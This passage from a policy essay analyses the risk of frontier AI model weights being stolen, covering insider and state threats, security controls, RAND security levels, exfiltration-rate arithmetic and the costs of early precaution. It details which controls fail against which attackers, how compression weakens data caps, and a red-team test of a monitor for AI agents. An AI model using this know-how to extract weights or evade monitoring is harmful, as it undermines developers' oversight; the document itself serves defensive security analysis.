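- sophisticated insiders, or insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights

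Anthropic calls any insider "sophisticated" who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition is based on access rather than skill, so it probably includes many ordinary researchers and engineers. SL3 requires protection against such people, so by its own account Anthropic fell short of full SL3 in February, whatever outside reviewers thought.

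The August report repeats that sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack chains are out of scope. An attack chain is a series of steps that gets an intruder to the target, and a novel one uses flaws that the defenders don't yet know about. ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's view that neither it nor any other leading developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic's view of its rivals is an informed opinion, because it cannot inspect their systems. Its admission about itself is stronger, because the report covers events up to mid-July, and by then most teams had met the targets of the security effort that began in April.

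Anthropic lists ten security controls in the August report but redacts its caveats on six of them and does not say which six. The redactions may be sensible, because the caveats would also be useful to a thief, but outsiders cannot use the list to check how strong the protection is.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons:

1. The company keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack.
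2. AI models are improving faster than defences, so the attackers a developer has to worry about are becoming more capable than it can reliably stop.
3. Developers are closing the easier ways to get at a model without safeguards, such as distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Anthropic has some control over the first problem, because it can keep its most dangerous models away from the weaker providers, though this leaves less computing power for those models. The third follows partly from Anthropic's own success at blocking distillation. The second is probably the hardest to deal with. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, but they have to fix most of the flaws that matter, because an attacker may need only a few.

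There is less evidence about OpenAI, which has not specified the class of attacker its controls should stop. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small company in India, broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude. They did this as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites people to look for flaws so that it can fix them (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). It is good that OpenAI runs such a programme, but it's a bad sign that so small a team got in, if OpenAI also has to keep out states. Even after breaking in, an intruder usually has to get past several more barriers to reach the weights.

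### Whether states are trying

AI developers act as if states are targeting them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting from US intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits from companies' worries about espionage, and the hiring shows only that developers expect attacks. Still, developers probably know more than outsiders about who has been probing their systems.

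Distillation is better evidence that Chinese companies want the models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has since February 2026 attributed distillation campaigns to seven China-based developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi. But the campaigns are also mild evidence against a successful theft, because a company that already had Claude's weights would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its answers. However, the Chinese government could have the weights and not share them with these companies, especially if sharing them might reveal the theft.

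State hackers have also attacked technology companies with the help of AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations at once, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases, but there is no sign that they were after model weights.

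AI is helping weaker attackers too. Anthropic (2026) argued in September that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that state operations used to have over individuals. CyberScoop describes two attacks from that report by hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the hackers took more than 2,100 access tokens for the Microsoft cloud accounts of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In the other, the hackers went from a single token stolen from a software developer to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

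This affects the ratings because RAND defines its attackers by staff, time and money. If AI agents can replace dozens of skilled people, a syndicate with $1 million may be able to do much of what cost $10 million in 2024, though it still won't have a state's wiretaps or legal protection. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet it, even if it has not weakened its security.

Expense is unlikely to stop a state from stealing model weights. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, and that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. A standard state operation costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale. If the stolen model would have cost $200 million to train, a $10 million operation breaks even with a 5% chance of success. This calculation leaves out the diplomatic consequences of getting caught, which may deter some states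 more than the expense, and the value of getting the model early, which could be much greater than the cost of training it.

The yearly risk depends on how often states try and how often they succeed. Suppose states launch five serious operations a year against the leading developers. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%. If each has a 10% chance, this rises to 41%. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows the real success rate or number of attempts.

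Even so, the evidence suggests that the likelihood of theft depends on the thief. Amateurs probably cannot steal weights from a leading developer. A criminal syndicate might manage it with difficulty, but the public would probably have heard if this had happened often. An employee with the right access might also succeed, and Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop one. A leading cyber power that made the theft a priority would probably succeed eventually. The main uncertainty is whether any state has made it a priority, since states could instead wait a few months for a similar open model.

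### Evidence that would settle the question

A legal duty to report thefts would make the public record more informative. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. A theft by a state that quietly used the model for research would not count. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, to the AI Office.

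Confidential reports would be enough for this purpose if the authorities published how many thefts were reported each year. But developers can report only the thefts they notice, so a count of zero would mean little without some idea of how many they miss.

Outside penetration tests could measure how often developers would notice an attempted theft. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test for theft could use a decoy file as large as a real model. The testers would have an OC3 attacker's budget, and some would start with an ordinary researcher's access. They would record how often they got the file out and how often the developer noticed. A year without reported thefts would be reassuring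 if developers noticed nine attempts out of ten, but not if they noticed only two.

Such a test would not show whether a developer could stop a state. A government would have to lend its own hackers to test that, since few private companies could assign a hundred people to the job for a year. Intelligence agencies could also publish how many state operations against AI developers they know of. US agencies have already named six Chinese companies they accuse of distillation, so they could probably release a yearly total of attempted thefts without revealing how they learned of them.

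## What protection against state attackers would take

Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly at or just below SL3, and a developer would need SL4 or SL5 to keep out states. To reach those levels, a developer would have to rebuild the places where it keeps its weights, restrict what its own researchers can do with them, and obtain hardware that nobody sells yet. How much of this is necessary depends on whether the developer stores a finished model, uses it internally or sells access to it.

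### What today's controls stop

ai.rud.is lists the ten security controls in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. They appear to be the same ten that Anthropic had described in February.

| Control | How it works | Main attack it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Copying the weights out quickly |
| Two-person approval | A second employee has to approve access to weights | A lone insider, or a thief with one stolen account |
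| Approved software only | Staff computers run only software on a list | Malware |
| Hardware keys | Staff log in with a physical key that works only on the genuine site | Fake login pages |
| Approved devices only | Only computers that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights | Using a stolen password on another computer |
| Storage restrictions | Cloud settings stop anyone saving weights outside the secure area | Moving weights somewhere easier to rob |
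| Short sessions | Staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour | Long use of a stolen login |
| Separate networks | Barriers divide more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Working inwards from an office computer |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual patterns | Attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed |
| Approved locations only | Systems reject privileged commands from unapproved networks | Using a stolen login from elsewhere |

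Six of the ten deal mainly with stolen logins or compromised staff computers, which are common ways into any company. These six would do much less against a state that tampers with a chip before delivery or recruits two employees instead of one. The limits on outgoing data are more useful there, because they slow a thief down however the thief got in.

Security controls work best together when one failure doesn't defeat several of them. RAND counts a layer of security as independent only if it should hold after every other layer has failed, and its sample systems have two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking them all would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. Real layers are rarely so independent. For example, Anthropic enforces its storage restrictions with the cloud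 providers' own tools, so a serious flaw at a provider might defeat several controls at once.

### How long a leak would take

A limit on outgoing data works because weight files are very large. The time needed to leak a file is its size divided by the amount that can leave each day. The table uses a file of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

| Limit | Allowed per day | Time to leak the whole file | Time if a tenth is enough |
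|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of one gigabit per second | 10.8 TB | 6 hours | 37 minutes |
| 100 GB a day | 100 GB | 28 days | 3 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's limit for an isolated network at SL5) | 1.6 GB | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| 5% of the file a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 384 MB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (RAND's example for researchers running their own code at SL3) | 77 MB | 100 years | 10 years |

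The last column matters because RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full file's data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression weakens these limits considerably. A developer that wants the full 20 years should therefore calculate its 5% from the smaller size, which allows only 38 megabytes a day.

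The SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 one, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and paper, and several people have to approve each transfer. SL5 also requires all the SL4 controls.

A developer has to cap the total data that all accounts can take out, as well as the amount for each account. RAND suggests that a developer might let up to 50 researchers each take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need over 230 years to leak the weights file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need less than five. Those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 21% of the file, far above RAND's own 1% example.

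At SL4 the cap has to be in hardware, such as a cable that can carry only so much data, because an intruder could change a software setting. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The answer must depend partly on the work, since a cap is easy to work under if the useful output is tiny compared with the weights, and very hard otherwise. A cap also can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

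### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND describes a sample system for each level, with roughly the minimum security its experts thought that level required. It doesn't treat these systems as a standard, and a developer could implement everything listed and still be vulnerable. The table shows the main differences between the levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with few connections | A completely isolated network, or special secure modules |
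| How staff use them | Through restricted software, or in an isolated room | Through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Mostly in person, and never alone |
| Staff checks | Background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for those with access | A programme like the one for US staff who handle nuclear weapons | Physical protection and counterintelligence support as well |
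| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Audited hardware and a strict list of permitted software | Products made in-house or recommended by extremely reliable sources |
| Buildings | At least two locked doors or checkpoints on every route in | More guards, and no phones or laptops near the weights | Several armed guards and frequent inspections of every device |
| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state attackers | A dedicated team searching for unknown flaws as well |

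The first step is to reduce the number of copies of the weights, because a thief will go for the least protected one. At SL2, researchers may still have untracked copies on the internal network. At SL3, they can't make their own, and no more than 20 people can copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit all access to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Selling a model through several cloud companies makes the weights harder to protect, since RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4.

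The biggest change at SL4 is that the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Requests to the model pass through a simple device that can do little else. The developer delays changes to the code that controls access by at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one. The hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs.

Staff checks cannot catch every insider. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but colleagues apparently noticed nothing in the other 60% or so, which is why two-person rules are still necessary.

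*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest security level into more detailed requirements. It is a first draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from leading developers, data centres and government. The standard would require every computer that can reach protected weights to be kept in a sealed room, usually without windows, with shielding against electronic eavesdropping and no wireless devices. Two cleared people would always be present. The weights would be stored in smaller "weight enclaves" that run only tested and approved code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, even if nobody noticed an intruder.

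Thiergart and colleagues would also screen everything that comes in. Malicious training data or code could sabotage a model or help someone extract its weights, and they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material made by a sophisticated attacker. Hardware poses the same problem to a lesser extent. A developer can inspect chips and test a sample before use, but it cannot make all of its own chips, and an attacker who altered one during manufacture might get past every other control.

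### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Encrypting the stored file is not enough, because the chips that run a model have to read its weights. Confidential computing partly solves this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so the rest of the computer never has them in readable form. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. RAND set three conditions for SL4: the protection has to withstand physical attack, the key has to stay inside the protected area, and the processor has to run only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

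Ordinary protected processors don't meet these conditions. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who defeats that processor may get further. Commercial chipmakers also don't design against physical attacks. That is reasonable for most customers, but a state might bribe a technician or intercept a delivery. Existing chips also can't stop someone from combining individually permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

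A secure weight module would go further by keeping the only copy of the weights inside a device. In RAND's version, the hardware would allow the module only to answer requests and carry out a limited form of further training. It would resemble the tamper-resistant devices that hold the master keys behind internet security, which use a key on request but have no command for revealing it. RAND thought the module would be far more robust than the other approaches it described, because no employee or group of employees could get the weights out.

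*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a field-wide research agenda from July, proposes developing such a module. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, consulted for the agenda, ranked the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Neither is among the six projects they considered most cost-effective, which are cheaper ones such as a shared library of security tools and specifications for test attacks. Several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business.

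The module is much harder to build than a device that protects cryptographic keys. A key is tiny, but a model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of today's chips. Many modules would therefore have to exchange data at high speed without exposing it. RAND knew of no such module in 2024. It did not settle how to copy weights from one module to another, how to keep them consistent during training, or how much freedom researchers could have without being able to work out the weights from the results. The module also would not stop someone from misusing the model through its permitted interface, including by distilling it.

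### How soon SL5 could be ready

A developer can take many of the steps now, such as deleting spare copies, tightening two-person approval, removing standing access, vetting staff and hiring people to try to steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues agree that some improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort. Shielded buildings, hardware caps and a security team of 100 need no scientific breakthrough, but they take time to put in place. Chips that resist physical attack and secure weight modules need engineering that has not been done, and reliable detection of malicious data needs research that might fail.

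RAND, which considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, wrote that some of the work might take years and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The draft standard of March 2026 targets 2028 or 2029. It aims to let developers switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have ordered the buildings and hardware years earlier. The team behind the standard is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers, according to *Guy*, a MATS profile of one of the team's researchers.

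The expectations in these sources are broadly similar, but they aren't independent. Sella Nevo led the RAND study and is a senior author of Gekker and colleagues' agenda, and several security chiefs advised both RAND and the SL5 Task Force. The dates are also targets set by people trying to get the work started.

Developers may well reach SL5 only after they have built models that need it. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. A developer that waits until it has such a model before approaching chip makers will be years late. RAND generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, but it says a developer that has to move up several levels quickly should start the slowest steps early.

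### Whether a file in constant use can be protected

Some people think SL5 is unattainable in any useful sense, because nobody can reasonably expect to keep a file that is in use from a determined state for two years. A state can attack staff, suppliers, buildings and software at the same time, and it has to succeed only once. They add that security levels tend to lead people to treat following rules as safety, and that even perfect compliance doesn't protect against attacks the rules missed.

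Those who defend the goal usually mean something less than certain protection. On one reading, SL5 means even a top-priority operation by a leading power would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. RAND's wording for SL5 is similarly cautious. Both sides could therefore accept that a state might still get in, and much of their dispute is about what counts as success.

An 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a risk of about 5% to 11% a year. This is much better than if a state were likely to succeed, but the risk is not negligible, and the chance of at least one theft rises with the number of targets. If three developers each had an 85% chance of keeping their weights secure for two years, the chance that none of them lost a model would be 61%. If the weights matter for only six months, the same yearly rates give each developer a risk of about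 3% to 5%.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed just as deeply. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has publicly tested a leading developer's defences against such an operation, so an exact percentage would be a guess. The sceptics seem right that a system built from ordinary parts and connected to the internet won't withstand one, as RAND said in 2024. They are less convincing about a system without that connection, because their strongest point concerns files in use.

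### Storing a model or serving it to millions

A finished model is far easier to protect when nobody is using it. A 2.8-terabyte file fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer could encrypt it, split the key among several people and lock the drive in a guarded room with no network connection. Most of the expense would be the room and the guards. A thief would need both the drive and enough pieces of the key. This would probably protect the model better than any developer now protects a model in use, and perhaps come close to SL5.

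Like deletion, cold storage of this kind can't undo an earlier theft, and it has to cover every copy of the weights. No one can use the model while it is in storage, but the developer can still bring it back later, or destroy the key and make the stored copy useless.

A busy public service, by contrast, sends out too much data to rely on a tight cap. If it sends each of 100 million users 30 kilobytes of text a day, or about 5,000 words, it sends out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole 2.8-terabyte file. Under RAND's 5% limit it could send only 384 megabytes a day, enough for fewer than 13,000 users. It therefore needs some other way to keep the weights inside, which RAND expected to be the secure module. Thiergart lists as an open question whether developers can serve models at all under SL5, and the draft standard avoids the problem by having no systems that the public can reach.

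Internal use falls in between. If a developer's staff and AI agents generate a billion tokens a day, roughly 4 gigabytes of text, leaking the file would take about 700 days, or 70 if a tenth of it were enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a plan that a less capable model carries out. The answers would also stay within a larger isolated network, so a thief would still have to get them out of that network.

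| Use after training | Who needs to reach the model | Protection that seems feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Locked away offline | Nobody, until several key holders agree | High now, at fairly low cost |
| Testing in an isolated room | A small team | Fairly high now, if the room and staff checks are good |
| Research inside the company | Many staff and AI agents | SL5 from 2028 or 2029, if the Task Force meets its target |
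| Public service | Millions of customers | Uncertain above SL3 without new hardware |

Developers can already serve a capable model to a vetted group under strict conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that versions of Claude for national security work were running in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. All users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks. This doesn't show that the system meets SL5, and the restrictions protect only those copies. The most capable model used there was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic was also selling the ordinary version of it through commercial clouds, which a thief would presumably have tried first.

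The security a developer needs when training ends therefore depends partly on what it does next. A company at SL3 that finds it has trained a very dangerous model can take the model offline within days and bring it back when it has somewhere safe to run it, so it doesn't have to reach SL5 immediately. Taking the model offline would hurt the company commercially, but much less than deleting it would.

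### What the security costs

Research would be slower. Common tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside give researchers full access to the weights, which breaks even the SL3 rules unless the researchers work in an isolated room. RAND thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict SL4 review because it depends on so much other software. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers could no longer make a quick change to the model and see what happens. Each enclave would also have to be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would go by encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, or at least require very different methods.

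The financial cost is harder to estimate. If each member of a 100-person security team costs $500,000 a year, the team alone costs $50 million, about a quarter of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Shielded buildings, custom hardware and delays would add to that. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford the payroll, and the lost time would probably hurt it more. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

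A developer would also depend on the government. Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as intelligence agencies can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting could be enough for SL5. But Thiergart warned in a talk that US clearances are too slow for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. A developer that excluded non-citizens would lose some of its best researchers. Thiergart suggested new forms of vetting, and rewards such as cheaper power for companies that reach a high security level. Gekker and colleagues' participants gave their top ranking to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company can provide for itself.

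Finally, outsiders would see less. RAND's sample system for SL4 bars third parties from the weights and the place where they are stored, and keeps important details of the security secret. Independent evaluators could still question a model through a restricted interface, but they would find it harder to repeat a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which required retraining the model. The public would also have to trust more of what a company says about its security. A developer could reduce these problems by letting a few vetted evaluators work inside the secure area. Somebody other than the developer should choose the evaluators, since a developer that could reject them would face little scrutiny.

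## Weighing theft risk against the cost of acting early

The value of early precaution depends on how often thieves succeed, how long the weights are worth stealing, how much harm a theft would add, how much of that harm precaution would prevent, and what the precaution costs. Nobody knows any of these precisely. Putting them into a formula still helps, because it lets readers see which ones matter most and replace any number they disagree with. The rates and dollar figures below are illustrative unless sourced.

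### The chance of theft

Let h be the yearly rate of successful theft and T the exposure period in years. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. When hT is small, P is roughly h times T.

If h = 0.05 and T = 0.75, the chance of theft is about 3.7%. This T is nine months, about the lead that a thief could have gained from a late checkpoint of Mythos Preview. To keep the chance below 1% over the same period, the developer would need h below about 0.013. If h stayed at 0.05, the exposure period would have to be under two and a half months.

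The total theft rate is the sum of the rates for each type of thief. If criminals succeed at a rate of 0.01 a year, insiders at 0.02 and states at 0.02, the total is 0.05 a year.

The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. A state that starts planning only when it hears of a model may need months to prepare, so the formula would overstate the risk of a short exposure period. But intruders already hidden in the developer's network could take the weights on the first day.

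### From a risk to a break-even security level

Let H be the harm that theft adds beyond what would happen anyway, s the share of that harm that early precaution removes, and C the cost of the precaution. Acting early is worthwhile if

P × H × s > C

If a model has a 3.7% chance of being stolen and theft would add $10 billion of harm, precautions that remove half of that harm have an expected benefit of about $184 million. That would justify a month of early testing and tighter storage costing $50 million, but not holding the model back at a cost of $1 billion.

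The same inequality gives the theft rate at which early precaution only just pays for itself:

h* = −ln(1 − C/(sH)) / T

A developer can wait until release to take precautions if its security keeps the actual theft rate below h*. The break-even security level is the lowest level that does this. Finding it requires guessing the theft rate at each level, averaged over the chance that a state makes the model a priority. The table assumes theft rates of 10% a year at SL3, 3% at SL4 and 1% at SL5, with precautions that cost $50 million and halve the harm.

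| Added harm if stolen | Exposure period | Break-even theft rate per year | Lowest level at which precaution can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 months | 14% | SL3 |
| $3 billion | 9 months | 4.5% | SL4 |
| $10 billion | 3 months | 4.0% | SL4 |
| $10 billion | 9 months | 1.3% | SL5 |
| $100 billion | 9 months | 0.13% | None |

SL3 is enough for a model that would do little extra harm. Cutting the exposure period from nine months to three lowers the requirement for a $10 billion model from SL5 to SL4. The amount of harm matters most, because it can vary by a factor of a hundred or more between models.

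### Why SL5 may not settle the matter

If SL5 means that a top-priority state operation has an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years, the annual hazard rate h is between 0.053 and 0.112, which gives a 4% to 8% chance of theft over nine months. If a theft would cause $100 billion in harm, early precautions that halved that harm would be worth roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. Early precautions could therefore still be justified for the most dangerous models, even at SL5.

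These figures apply only if a state makes such an effort. If there is a one in five chance that it does, the overall risk from this source falls to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

The result also depends on how SL5 is defined. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines each level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. One such attempt in nine months would leave a 5% risk of theft. If an attacker made back-to-back attempts for the whole nine months, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the risk would be about 21%. A rule that requires SL5 should therefore specify a probability and a period as well as an attacker.

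The timing of a security upgrade also affects the risk of theft. Suppose a developer at SL3 discovers when training ends that its model needs SL5, and the upgrade takes six months, the SL5 Task Force's target. At the rates assumed in the table, the chance of theft over nine months is 5.1%, compared with 7.2% if the developer never improves its security. If the developer instead takes the weights offline for those six months, and nobody can steal them while they are offline, the chance falls to about 0.25%, so most of the benefit comes from not using the model while security is weak.

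### What waiting after training costs

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait starts when training ends, although its purpose is to slow automated AI research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares two estimates of how much such a wait would delay progress if developers kept it up.

| Wait after training | Lifland | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
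|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is fairly small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

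Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would also like a longer wait. People who think AI is advancing too fast count the delay as a benefit, so for them C, the cost of acting early, may be negative. People who want faster progress see the same delay as the main drawback of acting early.

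The wait by itself does little to prevent theft, because the weights stay on the same computers. Even taking them offline for the 14 days would only cut the chance of theft from 3.7% to 3.5% in the first example. Halving the theft rate for the whole nine months would cut it to 1.9%. A short wait therefore helps prevent theft mainly by giving the developer time to test the model and improve its protection.

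### Deciding without reliable probabilities

These calculations use expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability, and that is awkward when the probability is little better than a guess. If h is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.5, the chance of theft over nine months is between 0.4% and 31%. The harm is even harder to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes a way to analyse such risks, points out that nobody can list all the harmful events that advanced AI might cause, so any figure for H may leave something out.

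The precautionary principle is an alternative for cases like this. As *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains, people generally reserve it for situations where they cannot assign probabilities or have no accurate model. One of its many versions, a mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would object to this, but it leaves open how much a developer should spend.

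A stronger version is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the $10 billion example, the worst outcome is a loss of $10 billion without the precaution and $5.05 billion with the $50 million precaution, so maximin supports acting early however unlikely theft is. But it would also support a precaution that cost $4.9 billion against a one-in-a-billion chance of theft, which seems absurd.

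Philosophers have tried to avoid such results by requiring a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", while Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to "realistic outcomes". Theft from a leading developer easily meets this requirement, since Anthropic admits it could not stop some attackers. But the catastrophe that follows the theft must be plausible too. If tests give good reason to think a model could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, the principle provides no reason for special precautions, even if the model is easy to steal.

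A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who showed that a rule which always puts a lower chance of catastrophe first conflicts with some conditions on rational choice that look modest. Roughly, one of them is that a small enough change in the chance of catastrophe can be balanced against ordinary gains and losses. A developer that followed the rule strictly would accept any ordinary loss to cut the risk of a catastrophic theft from 0.002% to 0.001%. Defenders of the principle replied that it was meant for deep uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to use, or for values that people cannot compare on one scale. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to both cases.

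These results count against giving catastrophe absolute priority, but not against giving it extra weight. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is for worst cases whose probabilities are unknown. It concludes that governments can justifiably regulate AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. That would support early precaution for the few models whose theft might contribute to such a threat. For the rest, calculating expected value with a range of estimates seems good enough.

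RAND similarly suggested that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. The developer would then have to show that a model is harmless before relaxing its protection. This approach works best if the assessment is quick.

### Keeping options open

A developer can restore access to a model it has locked away, but it cannot undo a theft. This difference matters even in an ordinary expected-value calculation, because the developer may learn more about the model while it is locked away.

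Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being very dangerous. Its theft would cause $100 billion of harm if it is very dangerous and $1 billion if it isn't. If the developer uses the model normally, the chance of theft over nine months is 3.7%. Locking the model away reduces that chance to zero but costs $1 billion in lost use. A four-week test with the weights offline costs $50 million.

| Choice when training ends | Expected cost, including harm from theft |
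|---|---|
| Use the model normally | $401 million |
| Lock it away for nine months | $1 billion |
| Test first, then lock it away only if dangerous | $183 million |
| The same, if the test misses half of the dangerous models | $317 million |

Testing first is the best choice here, even with a poor test, because the developer avoids the large loss in most cases where the model is dangerous, without giving up a harmless model for nine months. This works only if the developer tests before widespread use and acts on the result. A test just before release would come after most of the exposure to theft.

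A developer that deletes the weights can't bring the model back later, so cold storage is usually better unless the developer thinks its offline protection might fail or that it would be tempted to restore the model too soon.

### Precaution cuts both ways

Delay could leave defenders without a model that would have prevented an attack, or let a less careful rival take the lead. If delaying and not delaying could both end in catastrophe, maximin gives no clear answer, and counting only the risks of theft in effect decides the question in advance. A series of cautious decisions can also add up to a reckless result. Each delay might set a careful developer back only a month, but if all careful developers delay repeatedly, careless ones could end up ahead.

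The technology investor David Sacks opposes mandatory testing because he expects it to cause delays. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his warning that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks thinks this would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when anyone else does, the careful company makes a bad bet by stopping alone. This is a good argument against stopping, but a much weaker one against a short delay. If a delay has a 5% chance of handing the lead to someone else, it is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of AI going well under the careful company from 80% to a little over 81%.

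Amodei shares some of Sacks's concern about China but still wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises and agrees with Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. It is less clear how long a delay that lead allows, since Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

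Concern about rivals is also a reason to guard the weights, because one theft could shrink a country's lead more than several short delays would.

Many early precautions delay almost nothing. A developer can run quick tests during training, delete spare checkpoints, give fewer people access, and put unused models in cold storage while defenders keep using the models they already have. If these steps turn out to be unnecessary, the developer has lost some staff time and computing power. But before locking away a model that staff or defenders would otherwise be using, or holding back a release for months, a developer needs to fully compare the risk of theft with the risks of delay.

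### Whom the delay affects

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the effects of withholding a model from some or all users. In it, a developer already has a model useful for both attack and defence and chooses among four policies: controlled access, access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

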